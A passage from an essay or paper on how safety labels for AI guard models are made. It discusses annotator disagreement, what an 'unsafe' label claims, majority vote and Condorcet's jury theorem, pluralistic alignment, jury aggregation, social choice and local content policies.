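The third defence is that companies apply their own policies, so old labels have little influence on what they block. Published policies support this, and guard models that take a policy as input make it more plausible. But companies also borrow from each other's policies, and Alloula and colleagues found that changing the policy changed far fewer verdicts than it should have. To show that its policy determines the verdicts, a company would have to change a rule and check that the verdicts change with it.

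Finally, replacing a few annotators with a diverse crowd may make the labels worse. A crowd can correct a narrow team, as when LGBTQ annotators recognised that a comment expressed concern for gay relatives. But if a prejudice is common in the population, it will be equally common in a representative crowd. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give some annotators relevant facts and time to discuss an item, then check whether their considered view is closer to the crowd's original majority label or to the expert label. The considered view could also be wrong, but it would be less likely to rest on a misunderstanding.

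### What a label claims

Arguments about prejudice only work if a crowd can be wrong about harm, but whether that makes sense depends on what a label means. "Unsafe" on the picture of the slaughtered sheep could mean that most annotators called it unsafe, that it breaks a written policy, or that showing it does harm.

The first of these claims could be wrong because of a miscount, and the second because of a misreading of the policy. The third, that the picture is harmful, could be wrong even if the annotators counted and read the policy correctly. Own-view labels support only the first claim, and policy-based labels support only the second. A developer who deletes the picture because it is harmful is making the third claim, usually without further argument.

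Disagreement doesn't prove that the third question has no correct answer. In the 1840s, doctors disagreed about whether washing their hands would save women in childbirth, and it did. Some disagreement over safety labels is similar, because annotators misread dialects or don't know what a symbol means. In other cases, they have different viewers in mind. The sheep picture might frighten a young child but not a farmer, so two annotators who seem to disagree could both be right.

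Suppose two annotators know all the facts, have the same viewer in mind, and still disagree about the picture. Some philosophers take lasting disagreement of this kind as a sign that moral judgments reflect ways of life and not facts. Such disagreement is some evidence for their view, but it may also arise because the question is hard or because one annotator has a stake in the answer. The inference may also undermine itself, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral facts exist, yet few conclude that this question has no correct answer.

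Majority vote doesn't supply a correct answer either. If the majority's opinion made the picture harmful, the same picture could become harmless when a team recruited different annotators. The best argument that a majority could still be good evidence of harm is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and people err independently, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. With 101 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. We can't tell from the vote count which case applies, and people who grew up with the same prejudice don't err independently.

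Gabriel draws a similar conclusion about alignment in general. Because people can be mistaken, studying what they do or believe can't by itself establish what an AI system ought to do. A developer who tries to learn values from data still has to decide whose data to use and whether to leave out people with cruel or unreasonable views.

Gabriel thinks, however, that developers don't have to settle whether moral facts exist. In practice they can align a system only with somebody's beliefs about value, and he thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but people disagree about fairness too, and Gabriel admits that voting on how to vote could lead to a regress. People also can't publicly debate every picture, so somebody still has to apply the policy.

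The concern about relying on a few sources depends on what the labels mean. If labels record opinions, a small group is a poor sample of everyone else. If they are claims about harm, a small group may be right even when a larger one disagrees, so researchers should look at the reasons for the labels as well as how many people support them. In both cases, the norms can be criticized as illegitimate, because people may not have consented to a rule they live under, even if it is correct.

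### Keeping the ratings

The simplest remedy is to publish each annotator's rating along with the final label, so that later users can give some groups' ratings more weight. Rastogi and colleagues did this for DIVE. They paid $22.50 per annotator, or about $14,300 for the 637 whose ratings they analysed, which is roughly $14 for each of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Labelling all 86,759 items in WildGuardTrain at the same rate would cost more than $1.2 million.

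Teams can save money by collecting many ratings only for disputed items. Privacy is harder to protect, because a rare combination of age, ethnicity and education may identify a rater even without a name. But teams that already collect several ratings per item can publish them without the demographics at almost no cost.

### Pluralistic models and juries

Other researchers want the models themselves to reflect more than one view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective it is told to take. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

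The first approach suits a chatbot that someone asks about the ethics of eating meat, but not a filter, which has to either show the sheep picture or block it. Taken literally, the third approach would make a filter block the picture on 30% of attempts, apparently at random, if 30% of people called it unsafe. It would make more sense to report the 30% and let the operator choose a threshold.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that presents a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. A model steered towards a broad group can stereotype that group. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions if they are common, and its developers have to choose the population whose opinions it should reflect.

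They also found that tuning tends to reduce the range of views a model expresses. They compared how models and people answered multiple-choice opinion questions, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after it, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance between the two countries' answers was only 0.26. A model can be far from both countries just because it always picks the most popular answer, so the result doesn't show that Gemma's opinions are uncommon in both. The questions also weren't about harmful content.

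One earlier system combined a general model with models of particular communities and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt a model to a group or user from very little information. These advances make pluralism easier to implement, but developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow.

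Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks that model each member of a jury separately and then combine the members' scores. One family of formulas, for $n$ jurors with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, is

$$W = \left(\frac{s_1^{p} + s_2^{p} + \dots + s_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls and becomes strongly negative, the lowest scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. Suppose three jurors rate showing the sheep picture 9, 9 and 1, and all rate blurring it 5. The averages are 6.3 and 5, so the jury shows the picture. If only the lowest score counts, the jury blurs it, because 5 is higher than 1. Choosing $p$ is therefore a moral choice, and the formula makes that choice visible. The method also assumes that one juror's 5 means the same as another's, which is hard to check.

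### Social choice and public input

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it when people's feedback conflicts. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that researchers can now identify conditions under which alignment methods provably violate reasonable requirements for combining feedback.

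In an old example, three annotators rank three responses to a risky request: help, help with a warning, or refuse. The first prefers them in that order. The second ranks the warning first, refusing second and helping last. The third ranks refusing first, helping second and the warning last. Two of the three prefer helping to the warning, two prefer the warning to refusing, and two prefer refusing to helping. These majority preferences form a cycle, so a reward model that gives each response a single score can't match all three preferences.

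This circle can't arise with only two options, so a single safe-or-unsafe label avoids it. The theory is more useful for tuning chatbots on comparisons between several responses. Researchers can use it to show that a rule treats people inconsistently, but not to decide which people to include.

Public input is an attempt to answer that question by letting more of the affected people help write the rules. As an alternative to majority voting, Sorensen and colleagues point to Twitter's Community Notes, which looks for agreement between users who often disagree, so a large group can't get its way by numbers alone. Such methods take time, the people who turn up may be unrepresentative, and the principles they agree on may be too vague to decide particular cases. An annotator couldn't work out what to do with the sheep picture from a public vote for "respect for animals", so the organisers would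 need to test the wording on examples.

### Local policies

Countries and organisations could also write their own rules. This is attractive where the same image means different things in different places, and it keeps the rule close to the people it affects. But Gabriel doubts that local principles are enough. Governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI as they like, and some oppressive practices have wide local support. A local policy on political symbols could become a tool for censorship. He therefore wants some global limits, for which human rights are a reasonable starting point.

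Using a local policy also takes money and expertise. A small newspaper can write a page of rules, but it may not be able to test a guard model on thousands of examples in its own language. Testing only the final verdicts may also fail to show whether a model follows the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied how models apply organisations' own policies and found that, in one of the domains tested, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the policy. An organisation on a small budget should therefore focus its tests on cases where its policy differs from the usual one, because a model that ignores the policy will get most of the other cases right.
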